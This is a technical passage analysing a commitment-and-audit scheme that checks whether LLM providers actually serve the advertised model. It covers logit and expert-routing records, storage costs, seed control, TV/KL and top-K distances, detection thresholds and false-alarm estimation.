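A server can also break the assumption that a decision depends only on its own logits. Karvonen and colleagues point out that some mixture-of-experts systems limit how many tokens an expert can process at once, so a token's experts can depend on which other customers' requests are in the same batch. If an expert is full, the server may use a different expert from the one the recorded scores indicate. A provider that wants to pass audits would have to turn off these limits, or record the experts it used and accept a larger measured deviation.

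### What the server hashes

With these functions, Guo and colleagues give the server the following algorithm for each request:

1. Draw a random string r.
2. Compute h₀ from the prompt.
3. At every step, compute the logits with F and keep a copy, make the decision with S, and update the state with G.
4. Assemble the answer y and the token count T with D.
5. Compute ψ = Hash(r, ℓ₁, …, ℓ_N).
6. Send y, T and ψ to the customer, and keep r and the logits.

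With SHA-256, this adds only 32 bytes to an answer of any length. The server can feed each vector into the hash as it arrives but can finish the hash only after the last token, so a customer streaming the answer gets ψ at the end.

The string r is both the seed for the random draws and the salt for the hash. It must be long to work as a salt. Many sampling programs accept 32-bit seeds, which allow about 4.3 billion values, and someone with a copy of an open model could try them all until one reproduced the published answer. A string of 128 bits or more rules this out.

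The definition of S gives each step its own random bits rᵢ, while the pseudocode passes the same r to every step. Taken literally, the pseudocode would add the same random numbers to the logits at every token, which would badly skew the sampling. An implementation would presumably derive each rᵢ from r and the step number by a fixed rule. This detail matters for security.

### Forced decisions

Without forced decisions, the reference run could soon diverge from the record. In the example, the reference model might give "because" a logit of 12.541 and "since" 12.523. Adding the same random numbers gives 12.941 and 12.973, so the reference model would pick "since". Its later logits would then be for a different sentence, so comparing them with the record would be pointless.

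To prevent this, at each step the protected program in Guo and colleagues' scheme computes the reference logits ℓᵢ*, derives dᵢ from the recorded logits and r, and passes dᵢ to G. The reference run continues with "because". At this step its logits differ from the recorded ones by about 0.02, and the next step again compares two runs on the same text. Once the decisions are fixed, the rest of the computation is continuous, so small rounding errors should normally lead to small differences in the logits.

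With forcing, the reference model will also follow decisions that a cheaper model made, so the scheme guards against this by comparing logits instead of decisions. A single differing token might come from a near-tie or from fraud, but in a near-tie the two sets of logits are almost equal.

The best independent evidence for forced decisions comes from work on training. Reinforcement learning systems generate text with one program and compute the training updates with another, and the two programs' results differ for the same numerical reasons as those of two honest runs. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and then passed the same text through the training program (*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*). About 10% of the router decisions differed. Because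 these differences accumulated over the model's 48 layers with experts, 94% of tokens got a different expert in at least one layer, and the average token did in about six. Digits and mathematical symbols were affected most. The number of differing experts per token also grew with depth, from about 0.02 in the first layer to 0.21 in the 37th.

Ma and colleagues then recorded which experts the model used during generation and forced the training program to use the same ones. The training program still computed its own scores to weight the experts' outputs. This replay reduced the KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 of a dense model from the same family. It also reduced the number of tokens whose probabilities differed by more than a factor of two from about 34 in 100,000 to about one.

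Both programs in that experiment used the same tokens throughout, so the improvement came entirely from forcing the experts. The experiment did not compare BF16 with FP32, and its exact numbers do not carry over to an audit. But it suggests that an auditor who forced only the tokens would see a good deal of noise from flipped experts even in honest runs, and would have to set a looser limit for every mixture-of-experts model.

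A faulty record of routing choices can be worse than none. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a training system for coding agents, reports that an early version shifted the recorded experts by one position, so each token went to its neighbour's experts. This made every measure of agreement worse than with no replay. In another fault, the software failed to record many routing decisions and silently filled the gaps with zeros, and coverage fell to 24%. A provider with either bug would fail its audits even if it ran the model it advertised.

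### How much there is to store

Llama-3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. At two bytes per logit, the full vector takes about 256 KB per generated token, or about 256 MB for a 1,000-token answer. Mixture-of-experts models also produce router scores, which take about 165 KB per token in Kimi K3, with its 92 layers of 896 experts each.

Guo and colleagues avoid most of this by storing only the positions of the K highest logits. With top-20 sampling, the server keeps 20 token numbers. Two bytes can represent only 65,536 values, too few for a vocabulary of 128,000, so it is convenient to use four bytes per token number, and the record takes 80 bytes. For the router, the server keeps the numbers of the selected experts, each of which fits into two bytes. The protected program then measures how much the reference logits would have to change for the recorded entries to be the highest. Guo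 and colleagues call this the top-K distance.

The expert numbers soon take up more space than the token numbers. They need two bytes times the number of layers with experts times the number of experts selected per layer. The table gives the result for four models, using layer counts from Ma and colleagues for Qwen3, from AgentWiki for Kimi K2 and from the model card *Kimi K3* for that model.

| Model | Layers with experts | Experts selected per layer | Expert numbers per token | Total with 20 token numbers |
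|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | none | none | 0 bytes | 80 bytes |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 8 | 768 bytes | 848 bytes |
| Kimi K2 | 60 | 8 | 960 bytes | 1,040 bytes |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 16 | 2,944 bytes | 3,024 bytes |

Guo and colleagues estimate that even the largest open models need about 1 KB per token. This fits Kimi K2 well, but Kimi K3 needs three times as much. Storing each of Kimi K3's expert numbers in ten bits, which is enough for 896 experts, would reduce the expert record to 1,840 bytes. Some designs need to record less. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the first few layers select experts by a fixed hash of the token's number, so those selections can be recomputed from the text and don't need to be recorded.

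Some software already collects this data. vLLM has an option that returns the selected experts for each token as two-byte numbers, and RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a training system, stores them as four-byte numbers. *Miles v0.1* estimates that the records for a 32,000-token text take up about 60 MB for a model with 60 layers and eight experts per layer, and describes them as "cheap to replay but expensive to carry". Two-byte numbers would halve that size. A scheme that sends its evidence to the customer has to send far less data. The LOGIC system of Singh, Virga and colleagues (2025) sends about 25 to 31 bytes per token, based on the model's probabilities at selected positions, while in the two-commitment scheme only the hash leaves the server.

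The formula also applies to the prompt. The network routes every prompt token through experts before it generates any output, so the two runs could diverge from the start if those choices weren't recorded. This is one reason vLLM's option returns a separate list for the prompt. If a customer sends Kimi K2 a 100,000-token document and asks for a one-line summary, the server ends up with 96 MB of expert numbers. A prompt that filled Kimi K3's window of about a million tokens would produce about 3 GB.

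### The effect on speed

Guo and colleagues measured how much recording and hashing slowed down vLLM on two Nvidia RTX 6000 Pro cards. The dense models, Llama-3-70B and Qwen3-32B, lost 0.3% of their throughput. The mixture-of-experts models lost more, 0.9% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 1.0% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. This is expected, because they also have expert selections to record and do less arithmetic per token, so any fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the time.

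These are small models by current standards, and none makes nearly as many expert selections as Kimi K3. Ma and colleagues' replay method reduced the throughput of a full training loop by 3.45%, but that figure includes moving the records to another program and using them there. A provider of a very large model could reasonably expect to lose somewhat more than 1%, but far less than the 15% that Cai and colleagues measured for a single request inside a GPU enclave.

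### Why the hash has to come before the audit request

The auditor reveals itself only after receiving both the answer and the commitment ψ. If the provider knew in advance which requests were audits, it could run the advertised model for those and a cheaper one for the rest. If it found out after answering but before committing, it could still run the advertised model over the finished text and commit to a more favourable record.

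*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) uses the same order of events in a scheme that commits to features extracted from inside the network. It addresses a provider that serves one model to its users while answering the checker's questions from another. Every dishonest strategy it tested was either detectable in the statistics or required the provider to run the advertised model anyway, using nearly the full amount of compute.

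The choice of which answers to audit also has to come from outside the provider. If a public rule replaced the auditor and selected, say, every answer whose hash ends in ten zero bits, the provider could avoid selection because it computes the hash itself. Under greedy decoding, r has no effect on the tokens, so the provider could change r and hash again until the rule no longer selected the answer. Lim and Yong measured an attack of this kind on their own scheme, in which the hash of a run determines which parts of the computation the server must prove. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, each new attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

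Lim and Yong also require the auditor to accept only one commitment per request. A provider that could submit several and choose among them later would regain the same advantage, as would one that could answer an unwelcome audit with an error message and ask for the request again. Lim and Yong suggest tying retries to the original request and recording every missed deadline. Guo and colleagues' pseudocode does not cover a server that never sends a proof, so an auditor would have to count a missing proof as a failure, or at least limit how often proofs can be missing. To convince anyone else, the auditor also needs the provider's signature on ψ, since the provider could otherwise deny having sent it.

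### How long the provider has to keep the records

The server cannot recreate a lost record, because a second run would give slightly different logits, and perhaps different expert selections, and the hash would not match. The provider therefore has to store the data for as long as an audit can be requested, and keep the data for audited answers until it has finished the proof.

Guo and colleagues let the server delete its records after a fixed period and have the auditor reveal itself immediately, so the period can be short, though they don't say how short. For a service that generates a million tokens per second, records of 1 KB per token come to 3.6 TB per hour and 86 TB per day, excluding prompts. An hour's records fit on a few disks. Keeping everything for a month, so that a customer who became suspicious could request an audit of an old answer, would take about 2,600 TB. The period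 should be public, because otherwise the provider could excuse a missing record by claiming it had expired.

Conversations make it harder to delete records of expert selections. Servers usually cache the network's intermediate results for earlier turns so that they don't have to process the same text again. When a customer continues a conversation, the new answer depends on expert selections the server made during those turns, possibly hours before. The server has to keep the records of those selections as long as it keeps the cached results, and include them in the commitment for the new answer. Ma and colleagues solve the same problem in training by storing the expert numbers alongside the cache. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the numbers take up 1/128 as much space as the cache, or about 0.3 GB for a 40 GB cache.

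### The provider chooses the seed

During an audit, r goes into the protected program as an input hidden from the auditor. The program checks that the tokens follow from the logits and r, but it cannot check that the provider drew r at random. A dishonest provider could therefore try many seeds and keep the one it liked best.

Suppose answers with a certain ten-token opening tend to run long, and the model gives each of those tokens a probability of one half. A random seed produces this opening about once in 1,024 tries. The provider needs to compute the logits for the opening only once, so each further try takes almost no computation. It can try seeds until one produces the opening, then bill the customer for a longer answer. Every logit in the record is genuine, and the LDD looks like that of an honest run.

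If all the random bits come from one seed, the provider would need about 10³⁰ tries to control 100 such tokens. But if it could choose the bits for each step separately, as the definition of S would allow, it would need only two tries per token on average and could steer the entire answer. The model owner's commitment therefore has to include the rule that derives rᵢ from r.

The customer could remove most of the server's remaining freedom by contributing a random number to the seed, or the two sides could agree on the seed in advance, as in Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR. In either case, the server would need a separate salt, because a string the customer knows cannot hide anything from them.

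### Replaying the draw from twenty token numbers

The protected program can repeat the draw exactly if it has all the logits and r. The shorter record contains only the ID numbers of the top 20 tokens, so it identifies the candidates but lacks the logits needed to choose between them. The router doesn't have this problem, because the network uses all the selected experts without choosing among them.

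Guo and colleagues describe how to measure the distance between the recorded set and the reference logits, but not how to replay the draw within the set. Replaying it with the reference model's own logits for the 20 candidates would reject honest servers. Karvonen and colleagues found that a provider and a checker with the same seed agree on more than 98% of tokens, which is high for a statistical test but far too low for an exact one. Even at 99% agreement per token, a 500-token answer would match in full less than 1% of the time.

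The program could instead accept any returned token that is among the recorded 20. Honest servers would pass, but so would a provider that generated the answer with a small model, ran the advertised model over the finished text in one fast parallel pass, and recorded that model's top 20 tokens at each position. Most tokens from a decent small model would be among those 20, and the provider could replace the few that were not. Karvonen and colleagues object similarly to schemes that record activations, because such a record shows that the model could have processed the text, not that it generated the text.

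A simple remedy is to store the 20 logits along with the token numbers. At two bytes each, they add 40 bytes per token, which raises the record for Llama-3-70B from 80 to 120 bytes and hardly changes the one for Kimi K3. The program could then repeat the draw using the recorded logits and r. It would also have to compare those logits with the reference logits, since a provider could otherwise record the right 20 tokens with whatever logits made the draw pick its preferred token.

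## Measuring the distance between recorded and reference logits

At every step of an audited run, with the decisions forced, the protected program computes a distance Dis(ℓᵢ, ℓᵢ*) between the recorded logits ℓᵢ and the reference logits ℓᵢ*. In Guo and colleagues' scheme, the auditor receives only the distribution of these distances, the LDD. If a five-token answer has distances of 0.001, 0.003, 0.14, 0.002 and 0.001, the auditor learns that one of the five exceeded 0.1, but does not learn at which step or see the logits.

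A single distance for the whole answer would be much less useful than a distance for each token, because small differences accumulate. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared vLLM with SGLang, another widely used serving program, on the same BF16 weights of Qwen3-0.6B. Over answers of 500 tokens, their output distributions were 0.586 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. An average distance of about 0.0012 per token could produce that. A limit on the distance for whole answers would have to be very loose to let both programs pass.

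The recorded logits also have to come from the generation step itself. Price and colleagues made both programs follow a given text token by token, much as forced decisions do, and saved the logits at each step. When they instead used the programs' built-in function for scoring a finished text, it gave zero probability to at least one token in 37% of the answers that SGLang had written. A server that computed its logits after generating the text could therefore commit to values that differ from the ones it sampled from.

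### TV distance and KL divergence

Raw logits are a poor basis for comparison, because adding 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The two standard measures apply softmax first. If p is the distribution from the reference logits and q the one from the recorded logits, the total variation (TV) distance is

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_j |p_j − q_j|

and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

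KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_j p_j ln(p_j / q_j)

Suppose there are only three tokens, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. An honest server might have recorded logits that correspond to 0.69, 0.22 and 0.09. The differences are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01, which add up to 0.04. The formula halves this sum because any probability that one token loses goes to another, so the sum counts it twice. The total variation (TV) distance is therefore 0.02. A server running a cheaper model might have recorded logits that correspond to 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. The differences are 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, so the TV distance is 0.15.

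At a TV distance of 0.02, two samplers would pick the same token 98% of the time if their random numbers were coordinated as well as possible. Someone who sees only one token and has to guess which of two equally likely models produced it will be wrong at least 49% of the time at this distance, and at least 42.5% of the time at 0.15. The logits are far more informative, since the distance can be computed directly from them.

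The KL divergences in the same two cases are about 0.0015 and 0.047. The cheaper model's figure is about 30 times the honest one, compared with 7.5 times for TV. An approximation in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) helps to explain this. For small errors, the KL divergence is about half the variance of the logit errors, weighted by the tokens' probabilities:

KL(p ‖ q) ≈ ½ Σ_j p_j (e_j − ē)²

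Here e_j is the error in logit j, and ē is the probability-weighted average error. Doubling every error roughly quadruples the KL divergence, while adding the same constant to every logit has no effect. Errors on very unlikely tokens barely change either measure. For example, an error of 1 in the logit of a token with probability 0.0001 changes the TV distance by less than 0.0002.

KL divergence has practical drawbacks for an audit. Its value depends on the order of the two distributions, which Guo and colleagues' definition doesn't specify. It is also infinite if a token has some probability in p and none in q. Top-20 sampling sets every probability outside the top 20 to zero, and the top 20 can change between honest runs. When Price and colleagues repeated the same query up to 64 times, the combined top-20 lists contained 3–5% more than 20 distinct tokens for dense models and about 10%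 more for a mixture-of-experts model. An auditor who applied the top-20 cut before computing KL would occasionally get an infinite distance from an honest server. For a token missing from one list, TV would count only that token's probability.

The number format also affects the measured distance. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that converting FP16 logits to BF16 before computing the KL divergence changed the result by 31–124% in tests of 8-bit models. PyTorch's standard KL function, run in FP16, was off by at least 1% for more than 95% of tokens. The server should therefore record its logits in the format it computed them in, and the protected program should compare them in a more precise format.

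Guo and colleagues give particular attention to steps with a TV distance above 0.1. With two tokens, the gap between their logits must change by at least 0.40 to produce a distance of 0.1, as when the probabilities go from 0.45 and 0.55 to 0.55 and 0.45. If one token has a probability of 0.999, narrowing the gap by 0.40 lowers that probability only to about 0.9985, a TV distance of 0.0005. Large distances therefore occur mostly at steps where no token has a probability close to 1.

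Ordinary rounding rarely changes the gap between two logits by the 0.40 needed for a TV distance of 0.1. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-weight model, in BF16 and FP16. A typical logit differed by 0.026 between the two formats, which corresponds to a change of about 0.037 in the gap, or about one eleventh of 0.40.

### The top-K distance

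Computing the TV distance requires the logit values, which the compact record leaves out. For that record, Guo and colleagues use the top-K distance, the smallest total change to the reference logits that makes the recorded set I the true top K:

Δ(ℓ*, I) = min Σ_j |ℓ′_j − ℓ*_j|

where the minimum is over all vectors ℓ′ whose K highest entries are those in I.

Any such vector has a threshold t, with the entries in I at or above t and all others at or below it. For a given t, the smallest change raises the entries of I that are below t exactly to t, and lowers the other entries that are above t exactly to t. The total change is

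c(t) = Σ_{j in I} max(ℓ*_j, t) − ℓ*_j + Σ_{j not in I} ℓ*_j − min(ℓ*_j, t)

where each sum covers the full difference that follows it. Between two neighbouring logits, c(t) is a straight line, so one of the logits themselves always gives the lowest value. A program can go through the sorted logits from highest to lowest, update the total at each one with a single multiplication, and keep the lowest. After sorting, the time this takes is proportional to the number of logits.

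For example, take reference logits of 5.0, 4.9, 3.0 and 1.0, with K = 2. The true top two are entries 1 and 2, but the server recorded entries 1 and 3.

| Threshold | Change needed | Total change |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | raise entry 3 from 3.0 to 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 4.9 | raise entry 3 from 3.0 to 4.9 | 1.9 |
| 3.0 | lower entry 2 from 4.9 to 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 1.0 | lower entry 2 from 4.9 to 1.0 | 3.9 |

The top-K distance is 1.9. The changed logits are then tied, so a tie has to satisfy the definition. If the reference logits had been 5.0, 3.01, 3.00 and 1.0, the same record would have a distance of only 0.01, because entries 2 and 3 would be nearly tied.

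The search is unnecessary because the K-th highest reference logit is always one of the best thresholds. At that threshold, for every recorded entry that is too low, there is one unrecorded entry in the true top K, so t cancels out. The distance is therefore the sum of the K highest reference logits minus the sum of the reference logits of the recorded entries. In the first example, this is 9.9 − 8.0 = 1.9.

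The formula also bounds the distance for an honest server, whose recorded entries were the K highest of its own logits. If rounding moved each logit by at most 0.03 and one pair of entries changed places, the top-K distance is at most 0.06.

The top-K distance and the TV distance are sensitive to different errors. If both runs have the same 20 tokens at the top, the top-K distance is zero, even if the server's model gave the first token a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gave it 0.3. The TV distance would be at least 0.6. A swap between the 20th and 21st tokens changes the top-K distance, but these tokens often have such low probabilities that the TV distance barely changes. The top-K set matters more for experts, because the network uses all of the selected experts. Guo and colleagues plot the top-K distances for tokens and experts separately.

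### Why cheating should increase the distances

Guo and colleagues support the LDD with two propositions. Proposition 4.2 states that substituting another model introduces a systematic bias in the logits and typically produces much larger distances. Proposition 4.3 states that lower precision increases the variance of the logits and so broadens the LDD. The proof of both starts from the same equation, which in slightly different notation is

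ℓᵢ − ℓᵢ*(θ) = [ℓᵢ*(θ′) − ℓᵢ*(θ)] + ηᵢ

θ stands for the committed weights and θ′ for the weights the server used. ℓᵢ*(θ) and ℓᵢ*(θ′) are the logits that exact arithmetic would give with each set of weights, and ηᵢ is the remaining error. By these definitions, the term in brackets is zero if the server used the committed weights, leaving only numerical error. If the server used another model, the term depends only on the two sets of weights and the text, so it is the same every time the server processes that text.

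The equation does not show how large either term is. The logits of a lightly fine-tuned copy could differ from the committed model's by less than the rounding noise. The term in brackets can be zero for different weights, since reordering the neurons in a layer changes the weights but not the result. It is therefore reasonable to expect Proposition 4.2 to hold when the substitute is a much smaller model, but it is not guaranteed for every substitution.

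For Proposition 4.3, Guo and colleagues assert without proof that numerical errors have a larger variance in FP8 than in FP16. The standard theory of rounding supports this only indirectly. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) uses the usual model, in which rounding turns a number x into x(1 + δ), where |δ| is at most 2^(−μ−1) for a format with μ fraction bits. This limit is 16 times higher for FP8 than for BF16. But a higher limit on each rounding error does not prove that the logits vary more after billions of operations, because errors can cancel. A proof would need assumptions about how the errors are distributed and depend on one another. Du and colleagues are more careful. They prove the exact condition under which an error changes the chosen token, but label their estimates of error size as heuristic because the errors in individual logits are neither normally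 distributed nor independent.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that, on the mathematics benchmark MATH500, the probability of the same token fluctuated about six to seven times as much between runs in BF16 as in FP16. The limit on each rounding error is eight times as large in BF16. When Du and colleagues used FP8 only in the model's last layer, they reported a typical logit error of roughly two to five times the difference between BF16 and FP16.

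Anthony, Bikshandi and colleagues (2026), in *ZYFA*, used FP8 only for attention, the operation that lets each token draw on earlier ones. Compared with the KL divergence between two correct BF16 versions of attention, the divergence caused by FP8 was about 46 times as large for Mistral-7B, 41 times for Qwen3-8B and 24 times for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

The proof also describes the errors from lower precision as averaging out to zero, which is doubtful for FP8. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that a server rounds FP8 weights once, when it loads the model, and then uses the same rounded weights for every request. This rounding is a fixed change to the model, so in the equation it belongs in the brackets with model substitution, not in ηᵢ.

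This does not weaken the audit much, because distances have no sign. A logit that is always 0.1 too high and one that is randomly 0.1 too high or too low can give the same LDD. The scheme therefore detects cheating by the size of the deviations and does not show whether they are systematic. An auditor could find out by repeating a forced run many times and averaging the results, as Price and colleagues did with different versions of the attention operation. Two pairs of versions showed equally wide deviations in single measurements, but averaging removed nearly all of the difference in one pair and left a stable difference in the other.

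A provider can also reduce the deviations that FP8 causes. Anthony and colleagues rotated two of the inputs to attention before rounding them, which spreads unusually large values over many numbers, and subtracted an average from one of those inputs. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, these steps reduced the KL divergence from 24 times the BF16 level to about 7 times, and the attention operation took only about 4% longer than with plain FP8. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* describes a method that shifts the last layer's weights before rounding them. The shift doesn't affect the unrounded model's probabilities. In a rounded Phi model, it reduced the KL divergence even though the total logit error increased. Guo and colleagues' results for FP8 may not apply to a provider that rounds this carefully.

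### What Guo and colleagues measured

Guo and colleagues used the same four models as in their speed test, two dense and two mixture-of-experts, again on vLLM. They sampled from the top 20 tokens and compared the recorded logits with logits from an FP32 reference run. They took 500 prompts each from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from TriviaQA and WebQuestions, two sets of factual questions.

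The researchers used BF16 to represent an honest server and FP8 to represent one form of cheating. The other form was model substitution, in which they replaced Llama-3-70B with Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-14B. They did not test substitution for the mixture-of-experts models because larger versions were too expensive to run. They also left out overbilling, which they treat as a special case of substitution.

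The table gives the share of steps with a TV distance above 0.1, and the ratio between the FP8 and BF16 shares.

| Model | BF16 | FP8 | Smaller model | FP8 / BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% | 100 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% | 28 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | not tested | 74 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.0066% | 1.6% | not tested | 240 |

FP8 and BF16 are clearly separated on average for all four models. A 300-token answer from Llama-3-70B would average about five steps above 0.1 in FP8, compared with about one such step in every 20 answers in BF16. But with the strict limits they chose, Guo and colleagues could flag only a small fraction of individual FP8 answers.

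Ratios of 28 to 240 are between about 1.4 and 2.4 orders of magnitude, so the paper's phrase "several orders of magnitude" is too strong for the increase in these shares under FP8. The ratios are larger for steps with a TV distance above 0.3, at about 280 for Llama-3-70B, 70 for Qwen3-32B, 490 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 620 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but all are below 1,000. The phrase does fit the smaller models at the 0.3 threshold. The 8-billion-weight Llama exceeded it in 6.2% of steps, about 33,000 times as often as the honest server, and Qwen3-14B did so in 15%, or 2,500 times as often.

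The figures for the largest distances are the least certain. In BF16, DeepSeek-V2-Lite exceeded 0.3 at a share of 8.5 × 10⁻⁷ of steps, or about one in 1.2 million. With 1,500 prompts, the answers would need to average nearly 800 steps to produce even one such case. The ratio of 620 therefore probably depends on very few steps, and another sample could give a quite different ratio. The shares above 0.1 are more reliable, though Guo and colleagues give no error ranges for them.

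A more practical problem is that the protected program cannot compute the table's TV distances from the compact record. Guo and colleagues plot the top-K distances and report that honest and dishonest runs have visibly different tails, but they give no shares or ratios. If the record also included the 20 logit values, the program could compute a TV distance over those tokens alone, but the table's figures might not apply to it.

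### How much honest servers differ

Honest runs of Qwen3-32B exceeded 0.1 about 26 times as often as honest runs of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so a deviation that is normal for one model can be suspicious for another. The number of experts does not explain the difference, since Qwen3-32B has none. Qwen models may be more sensitive to rounding in general. Du and colleagues found that switching between BF16 and FP16 changed the network's internal state just before the last layer about twice as much in Qwen2.5-3B as in TinyLlama. They suspect that the precision used in training plays a part.

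The honest runs in the experiment all used the same serving program and the same type of graphics card. A commercial provider may use several chip types and change its software every few weeks. Batch size alone can change the distance. When Price and colleagues scored the same answers again with different batch sizes, the distance between vLLM and SGLang over a whole answer was 0.363 at 256 and 0.423 at 1,024, compared with 0.586 at the original 512.

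The distance also depends on the type of prompt. Rounding changes the probabilities most at steps where several tokens are plausible, and questions with one correct answer produce relatively few of these steps. Price and colleagues tried six prompts, including a story, a history question and a coding task, and found that the variation in the distance between the two programs was about as large as the distance itself. An honest server used mostly for fiction could therefore have noticeably more steps above 0.1 than the table suggests, even if it runs the same model in BF16.

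## Setting the largest deviation that passes

An auditor who has received an LDD still has to decide whether to accept it. Guo and colleagues use two thresholds for this. For an answer with T steps, they compute the share of steps whose TV distance exceeds t₁:

p(t₁) = (number of steps with a TV distance above t₁) / T

They flag the answer if p(t₁) > t₂. The threshold t₁ sets how large a step's distance must be to count, and t₂ sets how many such steps an answer may contain.

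For example, in a 500-step answer from Llama-3-70B with t₁ = 0.1, an honest BF16 server would exceed t₁ in 0.085 steps on average at the measured rates, so most answers would have no such steps. An FP8 server would exceed it in 8.5 steps on average, and the 8-billion-weight Llama in about 55. With t₂ = 1%, the auditor would flag every answer with six or more such steps. If the steps were independent, this would catch about 85% of the FP8 answers and wrongly flag about one honest answer in two billion.

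Guo and colleagues caught between 5% and 10% of this model's FP8 answers with the thresholds they actually chose. Part of the gap comes from how they chose them.

### The setup run

Guo and colleagues choose the pair once, before any audits:

1. The provider runs the deployed model and the version that the audit is meant to catch, here FP8, on a fixed set of prompts inside a TEE. This gives one LDD per answer for each version.
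2. For each candidate t₁, the auditor finds the largest t₂ at which the rule still flags more than 5% of the FP8 answers.
3. Among these pairs, the auditor keeps the one with the lowest estimated false-alarm rate.

Raising t₂ reduces both detections and false alarms. The search deliberately raises it until only about one FP8 answer in twenty is still caught. This is reasonable if the auditor checks many answers, because the chance of catching at least one FP8 answer grows with the number of checks, while a single false alarm could damage an honest provider.

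The setup run used 600 prompts, 200 from each of the three data sets. Five percent of 600 is 30, so about 30 FP8 answers determine t₂ for each t₁. With so few, the detection rate on new prompts can easily differ from 5%.

Arranging the TEE is harder than it appears from the procedure. Guo and colleagues ran their reference model in a TEE on an ordinary processor, which would not reproduce the rounding of the provider's graphics cards. To measure the deployed model's noise inside a TEE, the provider would need at least one graphics card with TEE support, preferably of the same type as its production cards. A provider that uses other chips might not have this option. Without a TEE, the provider has an incentive to make the supposedly honest run noisier than necessary, since a noisier baseline leads to a looser limit.

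### How many dishonest answers the rule catches

The table gives the share of dishonest answers that Guo and colleagues flagged, at an estimated false-alarm rate of at most one in 100,000.

| Advertised model | What the server ran | GSM8K | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | FP8 | 9.0% | 9.7% | 5.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B | 42% | 95% | 99% |
| Qwen3-32B | FP8 | 1.3% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
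| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | FP8 | 2.0% | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | FP8 | 10.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% |

Auditing a single answer is usually enough to detect a much smaller model. The exception is Llama-3-8B on school mathematics, where the detection rate is 42%. Worked solutions contain many steps that both Llama models predict easily, which probably keeps the share of large distances down.

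FP8 is much harder to catch. Seven of the twelve FP8 figures are below the 5% that the search aimed for, and the figures are also imprecise. The paper describes the split between setup and evaluation prompts inconsistently, but most of the percentages fit 300 evaluation answers per data set. If so, the lowest figure, 1.3%, would be four answers, and the true rate could plausibly be between 0.4% and 3.4%.

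Answer length may explain some of the missed detections. The rule uses the same t₂ for every answer, but the share of steps above t₁ is a very rough measure for short answers. If one step of a ten-step answer exceeds t₁, the share is 10%. With t₁ = 0.1, this would happen to about one in 590 honest ten-step answers from Llama-3-70B. To keep false alarms near one in 100,000, the auditor would have to raise t₂ to 10% or choose a larger t₁. Either change would let through many long FP8 answers that contain eight or nine suspicious steps. An auditor could avoid this by making t₂ depend on answer length or by auditing only long answers.

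Guo and colleagues call the choice of thresholds largely heuristic, and they also varied the 5% target to see how much that choice matters. The table combines the three data sets and gives the detection rate for FP8, followed by the estimated false-alarm rate.

| Model | Target 2% | Target 5% | Target 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 2.1%, 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.2%, 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.4%, 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.44%, 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.3%, 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.1%, 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
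| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.93%, 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.6%, 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2%, 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 1.3%, 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.6%, 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.8%, 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

They describe all of these results as acceptable. For Qwen3-32B, however, the false-alarm rate is 2 in 100,000 at a target of 6% and 6 in 100,000 at 7%, both above the limit of 1 in 100,000 that they use elsewhere. This model had the noisiest honest runs, so it has the least room for a stricter rule. For Llama-3-70B, the estimated rate at the 5% target is one-thousandth of the limit. If the estimates can be trusted, an auditor could have set a much higher target for that model and caught more FP8 answers.

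### The false-alarm estimate

Guo and colleagues tested about 1,500 prompts per model, and the rule never rejected an honest answer. By itself, this shows with 95% confidence only that the false-alarm rate is below about one in 500. To show in the same way that the rate is below one in 100,000, they would have needed about 300,000 honest answers without a false alarm.

They filled the gap with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that estimates how often events more extreme than any on record will occur. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a century of measurements. The usual method ignores the bulk of the data and looks only at values above some high level u. For a wide range of distributions, the amount y by which such values exceed u approximately follows one family of curves:

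P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The parameter σ sets the scale, and the shape parameter ξ sets how slowly the tail falls off. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−y/σ). A positive ξ gives a heavier tail, which makes extreme values more likely. Guo and colleagues fit a model of this type to the highest honest values of p(t₁) and use it to estimate the probability of exceeding t₂.

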